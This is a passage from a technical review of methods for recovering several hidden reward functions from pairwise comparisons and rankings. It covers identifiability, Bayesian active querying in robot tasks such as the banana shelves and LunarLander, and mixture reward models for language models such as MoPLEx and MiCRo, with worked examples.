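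These conclusions are compatible with the theorem of Zhang and colleagues. An impossibility proof for preferences in general needs only some populations that fail, and the theorem excludes a set of failures. The theorem also assumes exactly two modes, both following the Bradley-Terry model. Fixing the number of modes at two adds structure, and it is a strong assumption for a chatbot with millions of users.

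The format of the data is another obstacle for language models. The theorem requires at least five replies to the same prompt and the percentages for all ten pairs, but one of the datasets that Li and colleagues use has only two replies per prompt. With such data, a program can separate the modes only by assuming that preferences carry over from one prompt to another.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) addresses the more basic question of whether disagreement in pairwise data reflects lasting differences at all. Some of it may come from people who would have given neither answer if the form had allowed it. Every theorem in the table assumes that each answer expresses a preference from one of the modes.

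### Several answers from the same person

Separate rewards are much easier to recover from pairwise comparisons if the program can link answers given by the same person in the same mode, as in Birnbaum's test with repeated questions. A ranking is a set of such linked comparisons, which is why the theorems give strong results for rankings.

The proof for six items uses only one comparison from each of three separate pairs. A bundle of three linked answers is therefore generically enough to recover the mixing weight and each mode's preference on those three pairs. Two linked answers are not enough, because their four possible combinations give only three independent percentages for five unknowns.

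The two modes must have different choice probabilities on all three pairs. At the junction, they do when A is compared with T. If both modes choose A over some other turn with the same probability, that comparison gives no information about which mode produced the answer, and the remaining two comparisons are not enough to reveal the separate rewards.

Birnbaum's test needs only two answers because it makes the stronger assumption that both states of mind have the same error rate. This leaves two unknowns.

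Zhang and colleagues review several methods that use linked comparisons. Wu and colleagues (2015) collect comparisons of every pair from each user. Oh and Shah (2014) need only a few comparisons from the same mode, but they require further conditions on the data. Neither approach suits a driver whose mood changes between questions, because the program would link answers from different modes. A single ranking carries less of this risk because the driver gives it all at once.

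### A test of ranking length

Li and colleagues tested the effect of ranking length in a simulation with two, three or four modes and rankings of two to eight responses. Each response was a list of integers, one for each mode, and each mode ranked the responses by its own integer. They trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters to fit a mixture to these rankings, then measured how often it assigned a new ranking to the correct mode.

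With three or four modes, accuracy from pairwise comparisons was close to random guessing, even when the training data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 rankings. Longer rankings raised the accuracy. Li and colleagues report that the model recovered the modes once each ranking had more than twice as many items as there were modes, which they take as confirmation of the theorem.

However, the accuracy reflects both how well the model learned the rewards and how much one ranking reveals about which mode produced it. Even a program that knew every reward would often have to guess the mode after a single comparison, because several modes would have given the same answer. If the integers are independent and the modes equally common, the best possible accuracy is as follows.

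| Modes | Random guessing | Best possible with pairs | Best possible with rankings of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 98% |
| 3 | 33% | 58% | 96% |
| 4 | 25% | 47% | 94% |

Part of the improvement with longer rankings would therefore appear even if the model had learned all the rewards from pairs. But with pairs the model did no better than guessing, at 33% and 25%, when 58% and 47% were possible, so it learned almost nothing from them about the separate modes.

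It is less clear why. The pairs may not have contained the information needed to separate the rewards. The simulated rankings had no mistakes, so they lacked the pattern of errors that Zhang and colleagues' result relies on, and that result covers only two modes. The training method may also have settled on a poor solution, a known risk with mixtures that more data does not remove. Starting the training from the true rewards would help separate these explanations. If the model stayed there and no other solution fitted equally well, the failure would be due to the training method, not the pairs.

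## Recovering several rewards from rankings

Myers and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that has to put a banana on one of three shelves. The middle shelf is for fruit but is full, so the robot may knock other fruit off. The top shelf has some space but is used for cooked meals. The bottom shelf has plenty of space but usually holds toys. They use this example because sensible people can disagree about the best shelf, and a robot that collects rankings from several people may not know who gave which ranking.

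With unlimited answers, long enough rankings can reveal the separate rewards, but a robot in a real home might get only a few dozen answers. Myers and colleagues therefore combine a statistical model for estimating several rewards from unlabelled rankings with a procedure that chooses which behaviours to show next.

### The probability of a ranking

The designer first chooses the number of modes, $M$. Each mode $m$ has a linear reward $R_m$ and a mixing weight $\alpha_m$. In the model, a ranking of $K$ behaviours comes about in two steps. A mode comes up at random, with probability $\alpha_m$, and somebody with that mode's reward then ranks the behaviours by the Plackett-Luce rule. The program sees the ranking but not the mode, so it adds up the possibilities:

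$$P(x \mid Q) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{e^{R_m(x_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{R_m(x_j)}}$$

Here $Q$ is the set of behaviours on the screen, and $x_i$ is the behaviour in position $i$ of the ranking. Each fraction is the chance of picking $x_i$ from the behaviours that remain.

For example, the aggressive mode might give A, T and C rewards of 2, 0 and −2, while the timid mode gives them 0, 2 and −2. The ranking A ≻ T ≻ C then has a probability of 0.76 in the aggressive mode and 0.12 in the timid mode. If 60% of the rankings come from the aggressive mode, its overall probability is 0.6 × 0.76 + 0.4 × 0.12 ≈ 0.50.

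This model draws a mode anew for each ranking, even when the same person gives two in a row. That suits a driver whose mood changes, but it wastes information when people never change, because the program doesn't use a person's first ranking to work out which mode produced their second.

The program also needs a prior, which is what it assumes before the first answer. Myers and colleagues give every reward weight an independent standard normal distribution and treat all combinations of mixing weights as equally likely. A designer who knows more about the task can use a different prior. The normal distribution helps when there are few answers. If every ranking so far puts the faster behaviour first, maximising the likelihood alone would make the weight on speed infinitely large, and the prior prevents this.

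Multiplying the prior by the probability of the answers, and rescaling the result so that everything adds up to one, gives the posterior.

### One update by hand

Suppose only four explanations are possible, each with a prior probability of 25%: everybody is aggressive, everybody is timid, the rankings come from the two modes in equal shares, or everybody is indifferent between A and T and gives both a reward 2.6 higher than C's. The program then receives A ≻ T ≻ C, followed by T ≻ A ≻ C.

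| Explanation | Probability of A ≻ T ≻ C | Probability of T ≻ A ≻ C | After the first ranking | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All aggressive | 0.76 | 0.12 | 43% | 15% |
| All timid | 0.12 | 0.76 | 7% | 15% |
| Half aggressive, half timid | 0.44 | 0.44 | 25% | 34% |
| All indifferent between A and T | 0.45 | 0.45 | 25% | 35% |

For the first update, the program multiplies each 25% prior by the corresponding probability of A ≻ T ≻ C. It then divides each product by their sum, 0.44, to get the fourth column. "All aggressive", for example, gets 0.25 × 0.76 / 0.44 ≈ 43%. The program updates on the second ranking in the same way, using the fourth column as the prior.

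The two rankings conflict, which makes it less likely that everybody firmly prefers the same turn. But they hardly distinguish two opposed modes from universal indifference. If the half-and-half explanation is true, the program would need about 180 more rankings of A, T and C, on average, to favour it over indifference by 20 to 1.

It is better to ask for a ranking of four turns, adding a second aggressive turn A′ and a second timid turn T′ that each have the same reward as their counterpart. Drivers with either mode put two turns of the same style in the top two places 70% of the time, while indifferent drivers do so 33% of the time. About 10 such rankings would be enough to tell the two kinds of driver apart with odds of 20 to 1.

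### Sampling the possible explanations

Real problems have far more than four possible explanations. With two modes and eight features, there are 16 reward weights and one free mixing weight, and each can take any value. The program can multiply the prior by the likelihood for any one setting of these 17 numbers, but it can't rescale the products, because that requires adding them up over all settings.

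The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm does not need the total. It starts at some setting and repeatedly proposes a small random change. If the product is higher at the new setting, the algorithm moves there. If the product is only a third as high, it moves with probability one third and otherwise stays put. Only the ratio of the two products matters, and dividing both by the unknown total would not change that ratio. After enough steps, the chance that the algorithm is at a given setting is proportional to that setting's posterior probability.

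Mixtures make this harder because good explanations can lie in separate regions. Myers and colleagues show this with an example that has two equally common modes and a single feature, which is 50 for one behaviour and −50 for the other. One answer favours the first behaviour and one favours the second. The best explanations give one mode a positive weight and the other a negative weight, but either mode can have the positive one. A single chain of 2,000 steps sampled these two regions unevenly. Myers and colleagues got a more even sample by running 100 separate chains of 20 steps and keeping only the last state of each. In their main experiments, they used 100 chains of 200 steps.

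Where a short chain ends depends partly on where it started. This is harmless when the regions differ only in how the modes are labelled. But if one region describes two opposed groups and another describes indifferent people, short chains could give the less probable region too much weight.

To get one final answer from the samples, Myers and colleagues mention using either the setting with the highest likelihood or the average of the posterior. The average makes sense only if the modes have consistent labels. In the example with one feature, each mode has the positive weight in half of the samples, so both modes average to zero, and two strong and opposite preferences look like two indifferent people. Predictions of new rankings don't have this problem, because the program averages the predicted probabilities instead of the weights.

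### Choosing the next ranking

As in the Gaussian process method, the program looks for the question with the highest expected information gain. But a ranking of six behaviours has 720 possible outcomes, and summing over all of them for every candidate question would take too long, so Myers and colleagues estimate the gain by simulation.

The program draws $N$ settings $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N$ from the posterior. For each one it simulates a ranking $x_i$ that people with those rewards and mixing weights might give, then compares how well $\theta_i$ and the whole collection of settings predict that ranking:

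$$I(Q) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 \frac{P(x_i \mid Q, \theta_i)}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} P(x_i \mid Q, \theta_j)}$$

If all settings predict the same rankings, every ratio is 1 and the gain is zero. The gain is high when each setting predicts its own rankings confidently and the others do not. With the posterior in the last column of the table, another ranking of A, T and C has an expected gain of 0.16 bits, while a ranking of A, A′, T and T′ has a gain of 0.34 bits. (With $N = 100$, as in the experiments, the estimate can't exceed 6.6 bits, although a ranking of six could in principle provide 9.5.)

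The next problem is finding a good question, because there are about 1.4 quadrillion ways to choose six behaviours from 1,000. Myers and colleagues search with simulated annealing, which starts from one set of behaviours and repeatedly swaps one behaviour for another. It keeps every swap that improves the question and, early on, some that make it worse, so that the search doesn't stop at the first set that no single swap can improve.

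A "temperature" controls how often this happens, starting at 10 and falling by a tenth at every step. Under the usual acceptance rule, a swap that loses 0.14 bits has a 37% chance of being accepted at the start and almost none by the end. The program runs ten searches of 30 steps each and uses the best question it finds. It examines a few hundred of the 1.4 quadrillion sets, which is enough to find a good question but probably not the best one.

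A program that always asks the most informative next question may miss the best series of questions, because a question that reveals little by itself can make the following one much more useful. Finding the best series is NP-hard, even with pairwise comparisons and a single reward, so a practical program has to approximate it.

The older volume-removal method, which tries to rule out as many settings as possible with each answer, is guaranteed to achieve at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible result on its own measure, even when it looks only one step ahead. Myers and colleagues still prefer information gain, because the guarantee is of little use when people have to guess the answers to the chosen questions.

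*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) presents a method for choosing questions when an assistive robot must learn both what a user values and how the robot's settings affect the user. The method chooses questions that reduce both uncertainties and concentrates on the boundary between what the user prefers and what they don't. In simulation, it needed fewer answers to learn the user's reward than methods based on information gain. But it learns one individual's reward at a time, so the result doesn't show which rule for choosing questions is best for a mixture of rewards.

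### Moon landings and bananas

Myers and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In LunarLander, a simple video game, a spacecraft can land softly on a pad or stay in the air as long as possible. To get a varied set of flights, they generated ten random rewards, trained a program on each with reinforcement learning, and recorded 100 flights from each program. Eight features describe a flight, including its length, its final distance from the pad and its final vertical speed.

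The banana task used a real Fetch robot, a wheeled base with one arm. The 351 behaviours are all the combinations of three shelves, three speeds, three places to grip the banana and 13 positions on the shelf. Of the 13 features, three record the shelf and one records whether the robot avoided knocking anything down.

The rewards in the mixture are linear in the features, but the choice of features makes this less restrictive. Each shelf has its own feature, so a reward can rank the shelves in any order. Speed enters as both $y$ and $y(1-y)$, so a reward can be highest at medium speed. The designers had to anticipate these preferences when they chose the features, just as someone had to add the squared term for the left turn.

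Myers and colleagues compared choosing questions by information gain with choosing them by volume removal or at random. They simulated 75 pairs of experts with random linear rewards and random mixing weights. One expert from the pair answered each question by ranking six behaviours. The researchers matched each learned mode to a true one and measured how close the learned weights came to the true weights. They also measured how well the learned mixture predicted rankings of random sets.

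In LunarLander, information gain did significantly better than both alternatives on both measures. Volume removal did worse than random questions, which fits the concern about noisy answers. On the banana task, information gain predicted new rankings significantly better, but its advantage in recovering the weights was not significant. Myers and colleagues suggest that learning was easy with any questions because the set of behaviours was small, or because most of them had extreme values on some features.

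The shelf features may have contributed too. For any behaviour, exactly one of the three is 1, so adding the same number to all three weights changes every reward by the same amount and leaves the rankings unchanged. No question could reveal this part of the weights, but it still counts towards the error.

Myers and colleagues also tested whether better questions lead to better behaviour. For each of the 150 simulated rewards in LunarLander, they trained a program to maximise the learned reward and scored its flights by the true one. Rewards learned from information-gain questions led to significantly higher scores than those learned from random questions. The researchers did not repeat this test on the Fetch robot, because learning by trial and error on a real arm would have been impractical and unsafe.

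### Rankings from people

Real people then answered questions for both tasks online. In LunarLander, each of the 24 participants gave 40 rankings of six flights. The instruction before each ranking favoured one of the two goals with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, so each person's rankings came from both modes. The learning program did not have access to these instructions.

The banana study had 26 participants in 13 pairs. They read the descriptions of the shelves and stated their own preferences on a form, which may have made their later answers more consistent. For each question, one member of the pair was chosen at random to answer, again with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Because of pandemic restrictions, participants watched recorded clips of the robot.

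Each participant or pair answered 15 questions chosen by information gain, 15 random questions, and 10 more random questions to test the predictions. The table shows how much information gain reduced the number of questions needed, compared with the alternatives, for about the same quality of prediction.

| | Saving over random questions | Saving over volume removal |
|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, simulated experts | about 35% | about 60% |
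| Banana, simulated experts | about 25% | about 25% |
| LunarLander, 24 people | about 35% | not tested |
| Banana, 26 people | about 10% | not tested |

In the LunarLander study, the program needed 9 or 10 questions chosen by information gain to predict as well as it did after 15 random ones. On the banana task, choosing questions this way helped mainly at the start, and both methods led to similar predictions after 15 answers. Over the whole course of learning, the advantage over random questions was statistically significant in both studies.

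These savings come from comparing two ways of choosing questions for the same mixture model. The studies tested the mixture less directly, since they measured only how well it predicted new rankings. In LunarLander, Myers and colleagues knew which instruction had preceded each ranking, so they could have checked whether one learned reward favoured soft landings and the other long flights. If so, that would have been stronger evidence that the method recovers modes that mean something to people. The test would have been demanding, because with 15 rankings the less common instruction appears about six times, and those six rankings have to determine eight weights.

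The rankings were a lot of work. Participants clicked on six clips in order from best to worst and did this 40 times, for a total of 240 clips. But a ranking can provide up to 1.6 bits per clip watched, compared with 0.5 bits for a pairwise comparison.

With many modes, the number of rankings is a bigger concern than their length, because each additional mode needs enough rankings of its own.

Myers and colleagues propose starting with other feedback, such as demonstrations, and using rankings only for what is still uncertain. *MAVRL* (2026) develops a suitable Bayesian model, which learns from several types of feedback together. It has a separate probability rule for each type, so the designer doesn't have to weight the types by hand. In reinforcement learning benchmarks, combining the types led to more accurate rewards and more robust behaviour.

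### How many modes?

The method requires a value for $M$ before the first question. This is reasonable if two people share a robot, but nobody knows in advance how many kinds of driver there are, or how many moods one driver has.

Myers and colleagues suggest fitting the model with several values of $M$ to find the true number of rewards, but their results cast doubt on this method. In their simulation with five true rewards, mixtures of five and seven predicted new rankings best, but even the mixture of three was not significantly worse. A designer who relied on predictions could tell that one reward is too few but would learn little else about the number.

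Bıyık suggests choosing the simplest model that performs reasonably well, but says that the program chooses its questions for a fixed number of modes, so it can't choose them this way while trying several numbers. Using seven modes did no visible harm in the simulation, so as a compromise the program could ask questions assuming more modes than it is likely to need, then fit smaller mixtures to the same answers. Some of the extra rewards might be duplicates or describe nobody's preferences, which matters if the robot acts on them.

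The method's most impressive result came from the same simulated world, where, with five modes, information gain recovered the rewards and predicted rankings far better than the alternatives. But of the 1,110 behaviours, 10 varied widely, 100 varied less and 1,000 were nearly alike. A random question about six behaviours includes one of the ten most distinctive only 5% of the time, so random questions were bound to do badly. Choosing questions matters most when many behaviours are nearly the same, which is common in robotics but wasn't true of the banana clips.

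Methods that infer the number of modes from demonstrations have long existed. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) reviews several that use a Dirichlet process, a prior under which a new demonstration can join an existing group or start a new one. Choi and Kim added such a prior to Bayesian reward learning in 2012, and Arora and colleagues combined it with another method in 2021. The review notes that most methods for several rewards handle only discrete descriptions of the world, such as a grid of squares, and do not scale to large continuous ones. A robot arm's joint angles, for example, are continuous. With rankings, somebody usually still chooses the number of modes, as in Li and colleagues' work on language models.

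Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, treat the number of groups as a practical limit rather than something to discover. In the United States, powered exoskeletons for medical use need software validation and clinical evaluation, so a manufacturer could hardly get a separate controller approved for every patient, but it might manage three or five. It then has to decide how to divide the users among them.

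The PREC method needs only labels of "good" or "bad" for short stretches of movement. It first trains a neural network to predict how the robot moves, using everybody's data but no labels. It then adds a small network for each group, which turns the first network's output into a reward. PREC assigns each user to the group whose reward best explains all of that user's labels, retrains the groups' rewards, and repeats both steps. During retraining, each user's labels also count a little towards the other groups' rewards, which prevents the reward for a very small group from fitting its members' mistakes.

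Kim and colleagues ran tests with four simulated walking robots, in which 30 scripted users gave 50 labels each. They measured how well the groups separated users with different preferences, on a scale from −1 to 1. With two groups, PREC scored 0.64 and the best alternative 0.62. With five groups, PREC scored 0.54 and the best alternative 0.27. Controllers for three or five groups also satisfied users better than a single shared controller or one for each user, both on average and among the least satisfied 30%. Fifty labels were apparently too few to learn a separate reward for each person.

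The tests simulated users with formulas that had three hand-written criteria, and Kim and colleagues leave real people and physical robots to future work. PREC also needs a record of who gave each label, and it assigns each person to one group. It would suit the banana shelves, where the disagreement is between people, but it would fail for the LunarLander participants because they switched between two goals.

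### Each reward's own ambiguity

Two different sets of weights can rank behaviours in the same order, so a learned reward is usually one of many that fit the rankings. Myers and colleagues point out that a mixture may have this problem in each of its modes.

Larian and colleagues describe exactly what remains uncertain with a single linear reward. If people answer without mistakes, unlimited comparisons reveal only the complete order of the behaviours, so every set of weights that produces this order still fits. This ambiguity is harmless if the robot only chooses among those behaviours, because all the remaining rewards have the same best behaviour. It matters when the robot moves to a new situation, where two rewards that gave the old behaviours the same order may order the new ones differently.

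In a mixture, the reward of the less common mode is the hardest to estimate because few of the answers come from it. The program's estimate may then depend more on the prior than on the answers. The spread of the posterior samples reveals this, but the behaviour of a robot that acts on their average does not. This is a good reason to keep the whole posterior when the robot has to act on a rare mode.

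### Beyond linear rewards

The restriction to linear rewards comes mainly from the experiments. In the thesis, Bıyık states the mixture model for any reward function with a fixed list of parameters and adds the rationality coefficient. The formula for the probability of a ranking stays the same. The experiments set the coefficient to 1 and use linear rewards.

Bıyık explains that fully Bayesian learning is computationally practical only with a small number of parameters. A neural network has thousands or millions, and exploring them in small random steps would take far too long. Gaussian processes are not a ready substitute, because Bıyık's extension to them requires a single reward that doesn't change over time.

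Zhou and Biyik (2026) remove part of this obstacle in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. They first train a neural network briefly on some initial answers, record how its parameters change, and extract a few directions that account for most of the change. The program then adjusts the network only along these directions, which leaves few enough numbers for Bayesian learning.

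The program describes its uncertainty about the network's parameters by a normal distribution and updates it after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, which engineers also use to track moving objects from noisy measurements. Drawing many plausible networks from the distribution takes little computation, so the program can choose questions by information gain. On simulated control tasks, the method needed no more answers than four other Bayesian approaches, and sometimes fewer, and it ran much faster.

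The method still learns one reward from pairwise comparisons. Extending it to a mixture would require a second network and either several normal distributions or a rule that fixes the labels. Swapping the labels of two modes always produces a second region that fits equally well, and a single normal distribution has only one centre.

Some recent methods have several neural networks and still only one reward. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, train four "experts" on comparisons from up to 100 annotators who often disagree. A further network, the gate, decides how much each expert counts. The reward of a behaviour $\xi$ is

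$$R(\xi) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k(\xi)\, R_k(\xi)$$

where $g_k(\xi)$ is the share that the gate gives to expert $k$. This looks like a mixture with mixing weights, but the shares depend on the behaviour and not on the person. The model can therefore learn a reward with two peaks, but it can't represent two kinds of driver.

With several experts, robots trained on the learned rewards scored 84.3 on average across six simulated walking and running tasks, compared with 77.4 for the same model with one expert. The advantage was negligible with 10 annotators and grew with the size of the group. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that the experts capture different people's criteria. A more cautious reading is that the extra experts make a single reward more flexible and less sensitive to conflicting answers. That helps if the robot needs one policy for everybody, but it doesn't let the robot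 drive differently for a timid passenger.

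## Recovering several rewards from feedback on language models

The ranking of two chatbot replies can depend on the user, just as the ranking of the two left turns depends on the driver. In an example from *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a student asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One reply argues from nutrition and history, and another from the topping's effect on sales. A student in a nutrition class should prefer the first, and a student preparing for a business competition the second. Both would presumably rank a refusal last, as both kinds of driver do with the accident.

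The prompt is the same in both cases, so a reward that depends only on the prompt and the reply can't rank the essays correctly for both students. Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to generate RPR, a dataset of such reversals. Without the student's purpose, nine models chose the intended reply 49 to 52% of the time, no better than guessing. When a sentence stated what mattered, a single reward model trained on the dataset chose the intended reply 98.5% of the time. As with the driver in a hurry, one reward is enough if the program can observe the hidden variable.

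Preference datasets often leave out the purpose and can mix different standards of judgement. The public UltraFeedback dataset contains rankings of four replies to each prompt by helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well they follow instructions. Li and colleagues found that its replies ranked highest and lowest for truthfulness had nearly the same helpfulness scores.

### Lengthening the rankings

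Li and colleagues treat each of the four UltraFeedback standards as a mode, and do the same with 12 demographic profiles from Persona, a dataset of pairwise comparisons. Rankings of four replies are too short to guarantee that a program can separate four modes, and pairs are far too short for 12. Their method, MoPLEx, therefore lengthens each ranking before it fits any rewards.

The base model, which has not yet learned from these preferences, generates extra replies to the prompt. MoPLEx places them all below the original replies, in no particular order among themselves. For original replies $y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_m$ and generated replies $g_j$, the probability of the lengthened ranking under one mode is

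$$P = \prod_{t=1}^{m} \frac{e^{r(y_t)}}{\sum_{l=t}^{m} e^{r(y_l)} + \sum_j e^{r(g_j)}}$$

This is the Plackett-Luce formula with an added sum over generated replies. Because of that sum, a mode fits the ranking well only if it assigns low rewards to the generated replies.

Li and colleagues tested the assumption that the generated replies belong at the bottom of the ranking by scoring them with a ranking model trained on each UltraFeedback standard. Over 81% scored below the original replies, and none reached the top two places. This is reasonable support, but the scores came from a model rather than people and cover only UltraFeedback. The Persona results depend more on the assumption, because MoPLEx adds 24 generated replies to each Persona pair.

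Li and colleagues also present a proof that lengthening the rankings makes the mixture identifiable. The proof assumes that a generated reply could end up anywhere in a ranking, but MoPLEx always puts it last. In the earlier example, the parallel and crossed mixtures predict the same rankings of replies 1, 3 and 4, and adding a generated reply at the bottom of each ranking doesn't change that. More generally, two mixtures that predict the same original rankings also lead to the same lengthened ones, so no program can use the extra replies to tell them apart. The extra replies may still improve the fit, because they add the information that the originals are usually better than what the base model writes.

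### Assigning rankings and refitting rewards

In MoPLEx, each mode has its own language model, which also supplies the reward:

$$r_c(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_c(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model for mode $c$ writes reply $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability for the base model, and $\beta$ is a constant. A reply has a high reward if the mode's model is more likely than the base model to write it. This formula comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. To save memory, the modes share one base model with 0.6 billion parameters, and each adds its own small set of weights.

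The program doesn't know which mode produced which ranking, so it uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. In the first, it calculates how likely each mode is to have produced each ranking $\sigma_i$:

$$\gamma_{i,c} = \frac{\alpha_c P_c(\sigma_i)}{\sum_l \alpha_l P_l(\sigma_i)}$$

where $\alpha_c$ is the current mixing weight. For example, A ≻ T ≻ C has a probability of 0.76 under the aggressive mode and 0.12 under the timid mode of the earlier examples. With mixing weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the ranking is 91% likely to come from the aggressive mode.

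In the second step, the program refits every mode to all the rankings, weighting each ranking by $\gamma_{i,c}$. The ranking above gets a weight of 0.91 in fitting the aggressive reward and 0.09 in fitting the timid one. Each new mixing weight is the average of that mode's $\gamma$ values. The program then recalculates the assignments with the new rewards and repeats the two steps. MoPLEx assigns each ranking separately, whereas the method of Kim and colleagues sorts whole users into groups.

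Computing one reward takes a run of the language model. With 12 modes and 26 replies, that makes 312 runs for one ranking. MoPLEx calculates the reward exactly for only a few randomly chosen replies, the anchors, and estimates the others with a first-order approximation:

$$r(y) \approx r(y_0) + \nabla_h r(y_0) \cdot \left(h(y) - h(y_0)\right)$$

Here $y_0$ is an anchor, $h$ is the list of numbers that represents the text at the model's input, and the gradient $\nabla_h r$ measures how the reward changes with those numbers. The program averages the estimates from all the anchors. Using six anchors reduces the number of runs from 312 to 72.

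Li and colleagues report an average squared relative error below 5% on UltraFeedback for models with up to 34 billion parameters. A squared error of 4.8% corresponds to a typical error of about 22% of the reward. However, the approximation lowered accuracy on UltraFeedback only slightly, from 75.6% with exact rewards to 75.0%.

### What MoPLEx achieved

The tests used 452 rankings from UltraFeedback and 258 comparisons from Persona. Li and colleagues compared MoPLEx with five other methods. DPO and LiPO learn a single ranking model, while MiCRo, EM-DPO and MaxMin-RLHF learn mixtures of Bradley-Terry models. MaxMin-RLHF uses its mixture to train one compromise model. Clustering accuracy is the share of rankings assigned to the correct mode, and ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in the correct order.

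| | UltraFeedback | Persona |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering, best Bradley-Terry mixture | 27.2% | 19.6% |
| Clustering, MoPLEx | 70.9% | 57.1% |
| Ranking, best Bradley-Terry mixture | 60.6% | 53.2% |
| Ranking, best single model | 63.3% | 57.7% |
| Ranking, MoPLEx | 75.0% | 76.4% |

Li and colleagues summarise the results as average gains of 43.7% in clustering accuracy and 15.2% in ranking accuracy. Both figures are differences in percentage points. The clustering figure is the lead on UltraFeedback alone, and the lead on Persona is 37.5 points. The ranking figure is the average of the leads over the best single model, which are 11.7 and 18.7 points.

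The ranking accuracy overstates how well the mixtures perform. The program used each test ranking to choose a mode, then checked how well that mode's reward predicted the same ranking. If two modes disagree about a pair, one of them always agrees with the annotator, and this procedure tends to choose it. A single model doesn't get this advantage, and a chatbot couldn't choose a mode this way because it doesn't have the user's ranking in advance. The comparison with the other mixtures is fairer than the comparison with a single model.

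MoPLEx's clustering result on Persona is also odd, because it identified the correct profile 57% of the time. One comparison has only two outcomes, so if all 12 profiles judged the same pairs, a program could identify the profile at most 2 times in 12, or 17%, averaged over the profiles. The prompts or replies must therefore differ between profiles in a way that reveals the profile, and MoPLEx may have learned to recognise the text as much as the preference.

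Li and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributes. On UltraFeedback, ranking accuracy fell from 75.0% to 65.5% with one reward instead of four, to 70.7% without the generated replies, and to 71.6% when the rankings were broken into pairs. The last figure is still well above the 58 to 61% of the three earlier Bradley-Terry mixtures, so longer rankings explain only part of the lead over those methods. The generated replies helped only if they were varied, and added almost nothing when the base model wrote with little randomness.

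Not every standard benefited. LiPO ordered replies by truthfulness correctly 74.5% of the time, against 70.5% for MoPLEx.

### Using the prompt to find the mode

MiCRo, the method of Shen and colleagues, needs only pairwise comparisons and looks for the missing information in the prompt. Its mixing weights $f_k(x)$ depend on the prompt $x$:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x)\, s\big(r_k(x,y) - r_k(x,y')\big)$$

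where $s$ is the Bradley-Terry function. A request for a story can then give most of the weight to a mode that values creativity, and a technical question can give it to one that values accuracy.

Shen and colleagues start with an existing reward model of 3 billion parameters and leave its weights unchanged. They add one linear output layer, or head, for each mode, and a small network, the router, that calculates the mixing weights. Training minimises the average of

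$$-\log P(y \succ y' \mid x) + 0.5 \sum_k f_k(x) \log f_k(x)$$

over the comparisons, where $y$ is the chosen reply. The second term pulls the weights towards equality, so that one mode doesn't take over all the prompts. The training comparisons came from several standards of judgement, but the program did not receive the standard behind each one.

The heads nevertheless learned opposite preferences. On RPR, one of the ten heads agreed with 100% of the comparisons about clarity and 33% of those about creativity. Another agreed with 28% of the clarity comparisons and 90% of the creativity ones. The best head for each standard was right 92.1% of the time on average, compared with 65.9% for a single reward, but achieving this requires knowing which head to use for each standard.

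For the pizza essays, the prompt gives no clue. MiCRo's second stage therefore adds a sentence of context to the prompt, such as a request for easy-to-follow instructions, and trains the router on 50 comparisons with context for each standard. The heads stay fixed. For each comparison, the program calculates target weights with the Hedge algorithm, which moves weight towards the heads that predicted the choice well:

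$$\omega_k \propto f_k(x, c)\; p_k^{1/\tau}$$

Here $c$ is the context and $p_k$ is the probability that head $k$ gave to the reply the person chose. The router then learns to produce these weights from the prompt and the context alone, so it can handle a new request without a comparison.

With $\tau = 1$, the formula would be the assignment step of expectation-maximisation. Shen and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.001 or less, which makes the targets almost all-or-nothing. If two heads had equal starting weights and gave the choice probabilities of 88% and 87%, the first would get practically all the weight.

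With context, MiCRo was right 82.2% of the time on RPR, compared with 65.9% for the single reward. On HelpSteer2, where people had rated replies for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity, MiCRo was right 78.3% of the time and the single reward 76.3%. Accuracy fell on some standards, including storytelling, where it dropped from 83.8% to 75.3%. Giving the router 150 examples per standard instead of 50 raised that to 80.3%.

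The single reward in this comparison was not trained with context. The reward model of Pitis and colleagues was, and it was right 98.5% of the time on its RPR test. That model was larger and learned from about 34,000 examples, whereas MiCRo's router needed only 450 with context. A single reward can therefore do the task, and MiCRo's advantage is that it needs few examples with context.

The router helps less when the same prompts appear under every standard and nobody states the purpose. This may be why MiCRo's clustering accuracy on UltraFeedback was only 26.6% in tests by Li and colleagues, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four modes.

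### Inferring a new person's reward

Both methods learn a fixed set of rewards. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, instead train one network on comparisons from many people. The network predicts a new person's choice from the new pair and some of that person's earlier comparisons, without changing its weights. The person doesn't have to belong to any known group.

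Their mathematical analysis uses a simplified transformer, the type of network behind language models. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the features of the two options in comparison $i$, and let $z_i$ be 1 or −1 depending on which one the person chose. The predicted probability for a new pair with feature difference $d$ is

$$P = s\left(\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i d_i\Big)^{\!\top} U d\right)$$

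The average summarises how the chosen options differed from the rejected ones. The matrix $U$, which the network learned from other people, converts this summary into reward weights.

The conversion can't be right for everybody. Suppose there is one feature and the difference is always 1. A person with a reward weight of 1 has an average of 0.46, and a person with a weight of 4 has an average of 0.96. A $U$ that is right for a weight of 1 turns 0.96 into a weight of about 2.1 instead of 4. The program then predicts the choice with 89% confidence when the true probability is 98%. With several features, the distortion can also change which option the program predicts.

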